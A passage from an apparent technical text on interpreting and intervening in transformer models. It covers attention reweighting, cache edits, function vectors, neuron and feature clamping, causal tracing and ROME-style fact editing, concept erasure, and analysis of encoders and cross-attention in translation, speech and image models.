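( qᵢ + Δq ) · ( kⱼ + Δk ) = qᵢ · kⱼ + Δq · kⱼ + ( qᵢ + Δq ) · Δk

The last term is the same for every j, so the softmax cancels it. Only Δq · kⱼ can change the attention weights.

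Suppose two tokens have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and equal scores, so each has a weight of 0.5. Without the division by √d_head, adding (2, 0) to the query raises the first score by 2 and changes the weights to 0.88 and 0.12. Adding any single vector to both keys leaves both weights at 0.5. To protect attention to important tokens, a developer can remove the part of the query shift that changes those tokens' scores.

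The cancellation requires the same shift in every key, so it fails if a developer steers only some positions. It also fails in models with rotary position embeddings if the developer adds the shift before the rotation, because Δk is then rotated by a different amount at each position.

### Blocking attention between positions

A developer can stop position i from drawing on position j by setting their attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, as the causal mask does for future tokens. The block can apply to one head, one layer or the whole model. Within a single head, it is narrower than zeroing the head, which removes what the head copies from every position.

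Information can still reach a token indirectly when we block one attention link. Suppose a password is at token 2, the model will answer at token 9, and we block token 9 from attending to token 2 in every layer. A head in the first layer can still copy the password to token 5, and a head in the second layer can copy it from there to token 9.

Closing every route means blocking attention to the password from all positions outside it, in every layer. Nothing the model computes at those positions can then depend on the password's content, though its length still affects their position numbers. The architecture guarantees this however the model was trained, whereas steering offers no such guarantee.

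The drawback is that the model cannot use the blocked text at all. If even one position outside the blocked text can attend to it, other positions can get its information from that position. The block also does not affect copies elsewhere in the prompt, or text the model generated before the block began.

### Reweighting scores

A milder edit multiplies the influence of chosen tokens. If a head gives them a total weight of A, adding log c to each of their scores changes the total to

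A′ = cA / ( 1 − A + cA )

With c = 5, a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.36, while a weight of 0.9 becomes only 0.98. A value of c below 1 reduces the weight, and c = 0 blocks it completely.

Reweighting attention could make a model attend more to an instruction in a long prompt. However, a head's output remains a weighted average of the values already present, so reweighting cannot supply a concept that none of them contains. It also doesn't help if the head copies nothing useful from the instruction. Reweighting is also a weak way to suppress information. Reducing a token's weight from 0.2 to 0.02 leaves a tenth of its contribution, which later layers may amplify, and the information can still travel through other positions.

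### Editing cached keys and values

Adding a vector s to the cached value at position j changes a head's output at a later position i by

aᵢⱼ s

before the output projection. The effect is thus proportional to the attention that the head gives to position j. With a weight of 0.1, the output moves by 0.1s, and a head that ignores the token is unaffected. Adding a vector t to the cached key instead changes the score by qᵢ · t / √d_head, so it can attract or repel attention depending on the query.

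A single edit to the cache lasts for the rest of the generation without further computation, although the model keeps adding unedited entries for new tokens. With grouped-query attention, several heads read the same cached entry, so the edit affects all of them. Adding a vector to a head's output can still target one head.

Deleting a token's cached keys and values stops tokens processed after the deletion from attending to it, but the entries already cached for tokens that followed it may still contain its content. For example, if a password appears in the first paragraph of a prompt, the second paragraph's entries may still contain it after the password's own entries are deleted. Removing it fully requires recomputing the cache for everything after the password.

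Adding a steering vector to attention outputs also changes the cache, because later layers compute each steered token's keys and values from the altered residual stream. If the developer switches the steering off halfway through an answer, the remaining tokens can still attend to those stored keys and values. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of steering during generation in models with up to 70 billion parameters. The method reuses the cache, which avoids extra passes through the model.

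### Function vectors

A few heads can carry a compact representation of a whole task. In 2024, Todd and colleagues showed this with prompts that demonstrate a task through examples, such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →". They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for the same task. Next, they patched each average into prompts with shuffled examples, which no longer demonstrated the task, and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. The function vector is the sum of the averages for the heads with the largest effects:

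v = Σ_{h chosen} mean( headₕ )

Adding v to the residual stream in a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task, for instance answering a word with its opposite. This method uses the heads to find v but intervenes on the residual stream.

A function vector can trigger a task that the model has already learned, but it cannot confine the model to that task, because the residual stream still carries the rest of the prompt. Removing the chosen heads may not disable the task, because other heads may take over, and the model may be able to answer a direct request for the opposite of a word without using the heads that processed the examples.

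## Intervening on feed-forward layers: neurons, features and weight edits

Intervening on a feed-forward layer changes what the model computes from the information a position receives from other positions, whereas intervening on attention changes the information itself. A developer can set the values of individual neurons, clamp or remove features from a learned dictionary, or rewrite the layer's weights. The first two changes last only while the developer's code runs alongside the model, but Zhang and colleagues classify weight edits as permanent.

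### Setting neurons

Neuron r adds nᵣvᵣ to the stream, where nᵣ is its activation and vᵣ its output weights. Setting the activation to c changes the layer's output by

(c − nᵣ) vᵣ

The output can therefore change only along vᵣ. Multiplying the activation by a constant is even more limited, because it has no effect when the activation is zero.

Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so setting one neuron's value also affects prompts the developer didn't want to change. In the earlier example with two neurons, biology activates them as (1, 0), cookery as (0, 1) and chemistry as (1, 1). Setting the first neuron to zero removes biology but also turns chemistry into (0, 1), which later layers cannot distinguish from cookery.

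In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed a way to find "knowledge neurons", the neurons responsible for a particular fact. They used gradients to score each neuron's influence on the answer, then checked the result by amplifying or suppressing the highest-scoring neurons. They could also edit the fact in BERT by adding scaled word embeddings to those neurons' output weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-2 XL, a decoder with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that it transferred poorly. After the edit, the new answer was more likely than the true one for 28.7 per cent of facts, compared with 22.2 per cent before.

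### Clamping dictionary features

Clamping holds a feature at a chosen value c. If the feature has activation a_f and direction d_f, the layer's output y becomes

y ← y + ( c − a_f ) d_f

Setting c to zero removes the feature, and a negative c pushes the output in the opposite direction. The formula works for both a sparse autoencoder on the layer's output and a transcoder, which computes a_f from the layer's input.

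In the two-neuron example, the biology feature has the direction (1, 0) and is active only for biology. Clamping it to zero turns biology into (0, 0) and leaves chemistry unchanged, which setting a neuron's value could not do. But the clamp has no effect on a text about both biology and cookery, because that mixture activates the chemistry feature instead of the biology feature.

Adding only the difference keeps the part of the output that the dictionary fails to capture. Replacing the output with the dictionary's reconstruction would discard that part, which was about a third of the variance in the earlier comparison on Gemma-2-2B. A transcoder can also assign an activation to a feature that the real layer did not produce. If that activation is 3, removing the feature subtracts 3d_f from an output that never contained it.

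There is little evidence on side effects, especially for transcoders. In the earlier attribution-graph experiments, removing features behind a probe's score sometimes also changed the next token. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) cite earlier findings that steering with sparse autoencoders makes text less coherent. They also object to the compute needed to run large dictionaries. This objection is weaker for a plain ReLU dictionary, where reading one feature takes a single dot product, than for one that keeps only the k most active features and so must compute them all. Their last objection, which applies to any clamp, is that someone who has the model's weights can run the model without the clamp.

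### Causal tracing

To change a fact permanently, a developer has to choose which weights to edit. Meng and colleagues looked for these weights with causal tracing, a form of denoising that corrupts the subject of a sentence and restores one activation at a time.

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record every activation. The correct continuation is "Seattle".
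2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the clean activation at one layer and position, and let the model recompute everything after it.

The effect of that activation is

effect = P( Seattle | noise, activation restored ) − P( Seattle | noise )

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Because of the causal mask, that token is the first position with access to the subject's whole name.

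At the subject token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues then restored the residual stream while keeping the feed-forward layers at the subject token at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, so their information evidently had to pass through the middle feed-forward layers. They concluded that these layers turn a representation of the subject into facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

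Traces of feed-forward layers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once, often five or ten, so a peak marks a region rather than a single layer.

### The rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues tested their account with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the output matrix W of one feed-forward layer. In the key-value account of these layers, each neuron has its own key. Here the key k is the whole pattern of neuron activations that the subject produces, and v is the output that the layer should now give for it:

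W′ = W + ( C⁻¹ kᵀ ) ( v − kW ) / ( k C⁻¹ kᵀ )

C measures how strongly the neurons are active on ordinary text, here a sample of Wikipedia, and how often they are active together. The numerator multiplies a column by a row, so the added matrix is "rank-one", meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row, v − kW.

Suppose W and C are both the identity matrix, the key is (1, 0) and the new value is (0, 1). Then v − kW is (−1, 1), the denominator is 1, and both rows of the edited matrix are (0, 1). The edited matrix maps (1, 0) to (0, 1) and still maps (0, 1) to itself.

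For any other pattern q, the output changes by a share of the same vector:

qW′ = qW + s(q) ( v − kW ),  where s(q) = ( q C⁻¹ kᵀ ) / ( k C⁻¹ kᵀ )

So a rank-one edit is equivalent to steering the layer's output in one direction, with a strength that depends on the neurons' activations. In the example, q = (0.6, 0.8) gives a strength of 0.6, and the output moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). An edit can therefore also change the output for other subjects that produce similar activations.

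C reduces this damage where it would matter most. For example, if the key is (1, 1), the two neurons are uncorrelated, and the second has four times the mean squared activation of the first, then the strength is 0.8 for the pattern (1, 0) but only 0.2 for the more common (0, 1). Without C, it would be 0.5 for both.

To obtain k, the researchers averaged the neuron activations at the subject's last token over texts with different random openings. To find v, they started from the layer's output at that token and optimised it until the model gave the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model continued "[subject] is a". They then compared methods on 7,500 false facts from CounterFact, a dataset they built for this purpose.

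| Method, GPT-2 XL | New answer preferred | Also when reworded | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

"Preferred" means only that the new answer is more likely than the true one. ROME was the only method that did well in all three columns. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. It still placed Robert Millikan in astronomy, the same wrong answer it gave before the edit. Fifteen volunteers judged ROME's texts more consistent with the new facts than those from limited fine-tuning, but less fluent.

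### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at every combination of layer and token. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalised best at layer 18, close to the peak of the traces. They took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that this comparison used averages over many facts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, it should also predict which layer is best to edit for each fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and edited each one at nine layers. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise.

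The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success. Tracing alone explained 1.6 per cent, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger trace there (correlation −0.13).

This is partly because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the finding held for other measures of success and other editing methods, including fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues also varied the task, for example by erasing or strengthening the original fact instead of replacing it. Across all tasks and methods, the layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points. Tracing added the most when the task was to restore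 the correct answer to a noisy prompt, which is nearly what tracing measures.

Their tentative explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Since the stream accumulates information, an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They still credit tracing with showing that the subject's last token matters, which is where ROME works best.

Later work mostly supports choosing one layer per model rather than one per fact. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) used an improved version of ROME to compare the best single layer with the best layer for each fact. On CounterFact, the single layer reached 98.7 per cent accuracy in GPT-2 XL, compared with 100 per cent for the best layer per fact. On a set of biographies, the figures were 82.6 and 89.0 per cent, while the layer chosen by tracing reached only 68.9 per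 cent. The best layer differed between models but changed little between datasets, so a developer can find it by testing edits on a small sample.

Datta and colleagues also propose a cheaper way to find it. For each layer L, they compute

score(L) = Σᵢ g_L(old answerᵢ) · g_L(new answerᵢ)

where g_L is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's weights. The score is high when the same weights influence both answers in the same direction. Choosing the layer this way was at least 30 times faster than trying every layer, and improved the overall editing score by 1.94 per cent on average over tracing. Datta and colleagues report that tracing still beat choosing layers at random. This is compatible with the 2023 result, because an average trace can point to a good region even if individual traces say nothing about individual facts.

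The link also varies between architectures. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. In one of them, Dream, different methods for locating facts agreed with one another, but their correlation with editing success was only 0.33, because edits kept working well past the layers those methods identified. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on Gemma 3 with images and text. Compared with editing the last three layers, editing the traced layers scored less than half a point higher on three of five measures, 4.1 points higher on a finer test of generalisation, and 2.4 points lower on a finer test of side effects.

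### Why a readable direction may not work

A successful edit is also weak evidence that the model normally uses the edited site. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed this with attention heads. They repeated inference-time intervention on Alpaca-7B, adding difference-of-means vectors to the 16 heads whose probes best detected truthful answers. This worked much better than intervening the same way on 16 random heads, which often had no visible effect.

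They then trained a rank-one change to the output projections, with the aim of making truthful answers more likely. With o for the joined outputs of a layer's heads before projection, the edit adds

( a · o ) b W_O

where a and b are trained vectors and b is zero outside the chosen heads. Random heads now did about as well as the probe-chosen ones, and both came close to training the output projections in every layer without restriction. Among 24 heads tested one at a time, five were equally effective, and none of them had an accurate probe. The edits were less local than they appear, however. As Wang and Veitch describe the method, they restrict only b, so the strength a · o can still depend on every head in the layer.

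This contrast helps explain why adding a probe's direction to a feed-forward output often fails, as it did in the sycophancy comparison. Such steering assumes that the direction that best separates two classes is also the one later layers use. Suppose a layer's output is near (1, 1) for truthful answers and (−1, −1) for false ones. The first coordinate varies little within each class and the second is noisy, so a probe relies almost entirely on the first. If later layers use only the second, adding (2, 0) to (−1, −1) gives (1, −1). The probe now classifies the answer as truthful, but the model behaves as before, whereas adding (0, 2) would have changed its behaviour.

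ROME avoids this mistake because it optimises v for its effect on the model's answer. In the example, the gradient along the first coordinate is zero, so optimisation would change only the second. ROME's edit is also more selective, because the key makes it strong for one subject and weak for most others, whereas a fixed vector affects every token the developer adds it to.

Neither advantage requires changing weights. The equation for s(q) shows that adding the same vector at the same strength while the model runs would have an identical effect. A developer whose probe direction fails at a feed-forward layer can therefore train the direction on the model's output before giving up on that layer.

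### Many edits, side effects and implications

ROME edits one fact at a time, and the small disturbances from each edit add up. If each edit shifts an unrelated output in a random direction by 1 per cent of the size of a typical edit, 1,000 edits shift it by about 32 per cent of that size. A later version, R-ROME, makes repeated edits more stable by using the averaged key consistently throughout the formula. In Datta and colleagues' tests on biographies, with layers chosen by tracing, R-ROME raised the score for leaving other facts unchanged from 0.29 to 0.57, while accuracy on the edited facts stayed at 69 per cent.

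MEMIT, from the same group as ROME, inserts thousands of facts together and spreads the change over several layers. For one layer, with the new keys as the rows of K and the new values as the rows of V, it computes

W′ = W + ( C + KᵀK )⁻¹ Kᵀ ( V − KW )

where C now also includes a factor that sets how much weight existing associations get. This is a compromise between new and old associations, whereas ROME forces the new one to hold exactly. With the numbers from the earlier example, MEMIT would send (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), halfway to the target. EMMET, a related method, edits many facts at once but requires each to hold exactly.

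AlphaEdit instead limits the update to changes that preserve the outputs for a sample of existing keys. It cannot insert a fact whose key is a combination of those protected keys. According to Barez and colleagues, ROME and MEMIT substantially damaged general abilities, and AlphaEdit and the more recent CrispEdit have largely reduced that damage.

Editing a fact changes a model's answers about the fact itself much more reliably than its answers about the implications. For example, an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris should also change the model's answer about which country it is in to France. Editing benchmarks measure this as portability, the accuracy on questions whose answers depend on the new fact. Datta and colleagues tested R-ROME in three models on a set of simple factual questions. With layers chosen by gradient, accuracy on the edited facts was 95 to 99 per cent, but portability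 was only 48 to 60 per cent. In GPT-2 XL, editing at the chosen layer instead of random layers raised accuracy on the edited facts from 85 to 99 per cent but left portability at 48 per cent. Some of the failures may be due to other knowledge that these questions require rather than to the edit.

ROME's edits also work in only one direction. The update takes effect when the model produces the neuron pattern found at the end of "Space Needle". A prompt such as "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" doesn't produce that pattern before the model answers, so changing the answer to that prompt requires a separate edit.

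Barez and colleagues warn that people could use the same methods to insert misinformation. A single ROME edit leaves a trace, because it adds a multiple of the same vector to every row of the matrix. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how to identify the edited layer from this property, and the relation that changed from the edited matrix.

### Removing a concept from the weights

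Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose PISCES, a method that edits dictionary features within a model's weights to remove all knowledge of a concept, such as uranium. Doing this by editing facts would require listing every relation in which uranium appears.

1. Take a sparse autoencoder trained on the feed-forward output, and multiply each feature's direction by the model's output matrix. Keep the features whose highest- or lowest-ranked words concern the concept, and check them by hand.
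2. Multiply each neuron's output weights vᵣ by the encoder matrix to measure how strongly they contain each chosen feature. This is possible because the layer's output is a weighted sum of these vectors.
3. Where a feature's value is at least a fraction τ of its maximum over all neurons, replace it with −μ times that maximum. Then convert the result back into output weights.

If the maximum is 4, τ is 0.5 and μ is 1, a value of 3 becomes −4 and a value of 1 stays the same. The researchers left the remaining vectors unchanged because each conversion introduces a small error. Unlike a clamp, the edit requires no extra computation when the model runs and stays in place when someone else runs it.

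The researchers removed 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium, from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. ELM and RMU are unlearning methods based on fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's, with Gemma first and Llama second. For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned each edited model on texts that were about the concept but did not contain the test answers.

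| Method | The concept (lower is better) | Similar topics | General knowledge (MMLU) | The concept after relearning (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 / 24.5 | 38.0 / 58.7 | 56.9 / 92.8 | 52.1 / 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 / 73.6 | 40.1 / 77.2 | 57.0 / 80.7 | 79.5 / 102.3 |
| ELM | 15.0 / 21.2 | 53.9 / 71.1 | 89.3 / 98.2 | 85.4 / 103.1 |
| RMU | 21.8 / 8.3 | 77.2 / 86.7 | 92.3 / 99.3 | 79.4 / 93.2 |
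| PISCES | 14.3 / 7.7 | 84.1 / 87.6 | 97.2 / 99.4 | 51.5 / 65.4 |

PISCES removed the concepts about as well as the best alternative in each model, and did less damage to other knowledge in Gemma. In Llama, RMU matched PISCES on everything except resistance to relearning. Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise this advantage, but MEMIT resisted relearning almost as well in Gemma. The MEMIT-edited model had lost over 40 per cent of its general knowledge, so it may have been too damaged to relearn the concepts.

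AlphaEdit did as much harm here as MEMIT to Gemma's general knowledge and more harm than MEMIT did to Llama's, despite its reputation for few side effects. It also left most of the concept intact in Llama. AlphaEdit was not designed to remove whole concepts, so these results may be a poor guide to its effect when it is used to correct a list of separate facts.

Even with PISCES, the models lost 12 to 16 per cent of their accuracy on similar topics, and relearning brought their accuracy on the removed concepts back to more than half of its original level. The method's success also depends on the dictionary. Removal worked best for concepts such as golf and baseball, which had clear features of their own, and less well for uranium, which did not. The more features the researchers edited, the more general knowledge the model tended to lose (correlation −0.64). PISCES also leaves the attention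 heads unchanged, which may store some of the same knowledge.

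## Encoders and cross-attention

Nearly all the results so far come from decoder-only models. Translation systems, speech recognisers and image generators often also have an encoder, as do most language models that accept images. Many of these encoders, like BERT, have no causal mask, which affects when a monitor can read the activations and what each one contains.

A monitor on a decoder can score each token as it arrives, because activations at earlier positions don't change. In an encoder, each new token can change the activations at every position, so the monitor has to wait for the end of the input or rerun the encoder on all the text so far. Rechecking a text after each of its 1,000 tokens means running the encoder over 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 positions, compared with 1,000 for a decoder with a cache.

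Any position in an encoder could hold information about the whole input, and the last position has no special access to the rest. The vector at a word never represents only that word.

### What cross-attention connects

Write yᵢ for the decoder's stream at output position i, and eⱼ for the encoder's final output at source position j. A cross-attention head computes

qᵢ = yᵢ W_Q,  kⱼ = eⱼ W_K,  vⱼ = eⱼ W_V

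aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ( qᵢ · kⱼ / √d_head ),  for every source position j

headᵢ = ( Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ ) W_O

These equations are the same as those for ordinary attention, except that the keys and values come from the encoder and the condition j ≤ i no longer applies. Each decoder block applies self-attention to the tokens produced so far, then cross-attention to the source, then the feed-forward layer.

In the standard design, the source reaches the decoder only through cross-attention, so the flow graphs of Metzger and colleagues link the encoder's final outputs to every decoder layer. Adding a vector s to eⱼ changes the key at source position j by s W_K and the value by s W_V in all of those layers. The changes differ between layers because each layer has its own W_K and W_V. The encoder runs only once per input, so the edit lasts for the whole output.

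Editing the cross-attention output of one decoder layer has a narrower effect, because the other layers still use the original source. Setting the cross-attention output to zero in every layer removes the decoder's access to the source, so it can only continue its own text.

### Blocking one source token

Blocking cross-attention to a single source token is much less reliable. Suppose a system has to translate "red car stops". We follow one number, the amount of "red" in each encoder output. It is 1 at "red", 0.5 at "car" and 0.2 at "stops", because the last two positions drew on the first inside the encoder. A decoder head gives the three positions weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and copies this number unchanged, so it retrieves

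0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.77.

Now we block "red" by setting its score to minus infinity. The softmax spreads its weight over the other two positions in proportion, which gives them 0.75 and 0.25, and the head retrieves

0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.425.

More than half of the original amount still reaches the decoder. Before the block, "car" and "stops" supplied only 0.17 of it, but they now receive all the weight.

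As with the password in a decoder's prompt, removing the word's content requires either blocking the indirect routes as well, which here run inside the encoder, or replacing the word before the encoder runs. Subtracting the "red" direction from all three encoder outputs also brings the number to zero for every decoder layer, but it can leave a second copy of the content along another direction, as in amnesic probing.

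### How much a translation draws on its source

*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) measured how much real encoders mix information across positions. Its method, ALTI+, estimates how much each translated word depends on each source word and on each word of the prefix, the part of the translation already produced.

After cross-attention, the decoder's stream is a sum of one vector per source position and the vector that was there before, which carries the prefix. Leaving out normalisation and constant terms, let u be the total and t one of its terms. The term's share is proportional to

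max( 0, ‖u‖ − ‖u − t‖ )

where ‖ ‖ adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. Terms close to the total get large shares. Suppose one source word contributes (4, 1), another (−1, 0), and the prefix (1, 1). The total is (4, 2), with a size of 6. The three terms lie at distances of 1, 7 and 4 from it, so they score 5, 0 and 2, which makes their shares 71, 0 and 29 per cent. The second word gets no share although it changed the total, because its vector points the wrong way.

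ALTI+ then multiplies the shares through the layers, as attention rollout does with attention weights. In a German-English model with six encoder layers, an average of 41 per cent of each encoder output came from the token at the same position. The figure was 47 per cent in M2M, a multilingual model with twelve encoder layers, so in both models more than half of each output came, on average, from elsewhere in the sentence.

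The cross-attention heads in these models also have an attention sink, the marker at the end of the source sentence. In most layers, the prefix contributed more when this marker received more weight. An attention map that highlights the marker is therefore a sign that the decoder is relying on its own earlier words.

Ferrando and colleagues also provoked hallucinations (fluent translations unrelated to the source) by inserting an unknown-word marker into the prefix. The source's share fell sharply, which suggests using a low share to detect hallucinations. But the share was also low for translations from English into Zulu and Xhosa, so a detector with one threshold for all languages might flag translations into these two far more often. The method also skips the decoder's feed-forward layers and its output matrix. It explains the final vector rather than the choice of a particular word.

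### Reading the encoder through the decoder

The logit lens has no direct counterpart in an encoder, because the encoder's stream never passes through the output matrix. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, use the whole decoder as the lens. With n encoder layers and an input w, they compare

normal output = Decoder( Norm( Encoderₙ(w) ) )

DecoderLens at layer i = Decoder( Norm( Encoderᵢ(w) ) )

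The decoder attends to encoder layer i as if it were the last and generates a complete answer, with no extra training. The table shows the results for four kinds of model.

| Task and model | Output from early layers | Where correct output appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of 193 countries, Flan-T5 (24 encoder layers) | Often the question repeated | With capitalised prompts, most often in a middle layer |
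| Solving logical formulas, small model (6) | Well-formed answers, no better than chance | Simple formulas at layer 3, harder ones later |
| Translation, NLLB-600M (12) | Fluent sentences unrelated to the source | From about halfway, except into Xhosa and Zulu |
| Transcription, Whisper-medium (24) | Nothing, then irrelevant or repeated words | Mostly from about layer 15 |

The answers did not always improve with depth. Asked for the capital of Colombia, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 answered Bogotá when the decoder used encoder layer 12, gave wrong answers at layers 16, 19 and 21, including "Buenos Aires", and answered Bogotá again at the last layer. With lower-case prompts, the last layer was always the most accurate. Langedijk and colleagues suspect that tokenisation matters, since 188 of the 193 country names are split into several tokens in lower case, but only 87 are when capitalised.

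In the logic model, the answer develops across the encoder's layers. One formula required exactly one of "not a" and "not d" to be true. When the decoder read from layer 3, it treated each variable separately and made both false, apparently because each appears with a "not". When it read from layer 4, it took their relation into account and correctly made a false and d true.

Fluent output decoded from a middle layer is weak evidence that the layer holds a meaningful answer. The logic model's decoder produced correctly formatted answers even when it received random noise. Failure to decode an answer doesn't clearly show that the layer lacks one either, because the decoder never learned to use intermediate layers.

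*Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) provides a test of this second point. It applies the same technique to two speech models that share the 32-layer encoder of Whisper-large-v3. With Whisper's decoder, only the last two layers gave proper transcriptions. Layers 27 to 30 often led to endless repetition, and layer 26 turned a sentence beginning "Yes, I need repose" into "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." With Qwen2-Audio, which feeds the encoder's output to a general language model, the last five layers gave accurate transcriptions. Some layers therefore held enough information to transcribe the speech even though Whisper's decoder could not use it.

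Probe results support the same conclusion. A linear probe for the speaker's accent, trained on activations averaged over each recording, reached its highest accuracy at layer 22, 97.0 per cent across four accents. With Whisper's decoder, the lens mostly produced empty text or stray punctuation up to that layer.

The lens can also reveal more about the decoder than the encoder. When decoding from earlier encoder layers, Qwen2-Audio produced "Kids are talking by the door" for 390 of 400 recordings in three languages. Glazer and colleagues think the model had memorised the sentence from its training data.

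### Cross-attention in speech recognisers

Developers use cross-attention weights to estimate when each word occurs in a recording, assuming that the weights reflect what the output depends on. Papi, Fucci and colleagues tested this assumption in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025), using three models that transcribe English or Italian speech, two of which also translate it. They masked random parts of each recording 20,000 times and measured how much the probability of each output token changed. They then repeated the test on the encoder's output, setting random positions to zero.

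The best averages of the weights had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.63 with the importance of the sound, and of 0.52 to 0.75 with the importance of the encoder outputs. The second range is higher partly because that comparison leaves out the mixing inside the encoder. The share of variance that two measures have in common is the square of their correlation, so it is 24 to 40 per cent for the sound and 27 to 56 per cent for the encoder outputs. Papi and colleagues overstate these shares by reading the correlations themselves as percentages of the relevance that the weights capture.

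Averaging over heads helped. In the smallest model, the best single head reached 0.52 and the best layer average reached 0.59, while the first two of its six decoder layers stayed below 0.2. Recording the weights was also much faster than masking. With this model, transcribing the test set and recording the weights took about 2.5 minutes, compared with about 27 hours for the masking tests.

Whisper sometimes repeats a phrase hundreds of times, and intervening on cross-attention can stop this. Glazer and colleagues collected 102 recordings prone to this fault and changed one component of the decoder at a time, either setting its output to zero or patching in its output from a clean recording. Patching cross-attention in layer 23 stopped the repetition in 76 per cent of cases, and patching it in layer 18 stopped another 13 per cent. Intervening on a single head in layer 18, out of 640 cross-attention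 heads, suppressed 78.1 per cent of repetitions. Changing self-attention or the feed-forward layers had no measurable effect.

A plausible reason is that cross-attention determines which part of the recording the decoder uses, so a head that keeps attending to the same moment could cause a loop. These figures count repetitions that stopped, so a developer would also need to measure how the edit changes the error rate on ordinary recordings before using it.

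The encoder can cause errors that seem to come from the decoder. Glazer and colleagues created 700 spoken sentences with an unexpected word, such as "white lice" where "white rice" is more natural. Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 of them. Replacing encoder activations with those from white noise restored the spoken word in 130 of those cases, and doing the same in the decoder restored it in 126. They conclude that the encoder already carries expectations about meaning. The totals appear to count a case as restored if intervening on any one of many components restored the word, which makes success easier. The test also covered only sentences that Whisper had got wrong, so it doesn't show how many correct words the same edits would spoil.

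The decoder's residual stream worked well for monitoring. A probe at the end-of-text token separated Whisper's perfect transcriptions from its worst ones with 93.4 per cent accuracy on one dataset and 88.1 per cent on another, both at layer 22. The first test set had just over 100 recordings, and telling the extremes apart is easier than grading ordinary transcriptions. Because the probe uses the last token, it can flag a transcription only after it is finished.

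### Image generators: the text encoder or cross-attention

A text-to-image model has a text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors, and a diffusion model, which uses them to turn noise into a picture over one or more steps. A developer can change a concept by editing the encoder's output or the attention through which the diffusion model uses it. An edit to the encoder's output applies to every layer and step, while an edit to attention can target a few layers, certain steps or one region of the picture.

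*Follow the Flow* (Kaplan, Toker and colleagues, 2025) says that earlier attempts to make pictures match their prompts focused on the diffusion model, especially its cross-attention. Those methods assume that each word's vector represents that word. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues encoded a whole prompt, kept the vectors of one token or phrase, and replaced the rest with vectors from an empty prompt made of padding. They then generated a picture and asked a vision-language model what it showed.

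The meaning of a word or phrase was usually concentrated in one or two tokens. "Pelican" consists of the tokens "pe", "lic" and "an", and when each was tested by generating a picture, only "lic" produced a pelican. Removing the tokens that failed this test from 339 prompts raised the share of matching pictures from 83.5 to 87.0 per cent, a net gain of 12 prompts. Generating pictures to find those tokens is slow, but a linear classifier on the encoder's output identified them with 83 per cent accuracy.

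Content leaked between different words or phrases in about 11 per cent of 15,950 pairs. In "a pool by a table", the vector for "pool" produced a billiard table. In a prompt about a zebra standing near a bus station, the model drew a zebra crossing. These results come from a version of FLUX, whose text encoder has no causal mask, and content leaked from earlier words to later ones about as often as the reverse. The text encoders of SDXL-Turbo and SANA, which were also tested, have a causal mask, which rules out leaks from later words to earlier ones.

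The 11 per cent figure is hard to compare with the result for the translation models, where more than half of each encoder output came from other positions. ALTI+ measures every kind of influence, including grammar, while Kaplan and colleagues counted only objects and properties that became visible in a picture, and the models also differ. Masking a phrase at the encoder's output may therefore remove its visible content in most prompts, but a developer who needs a guarantee can't rely on it.

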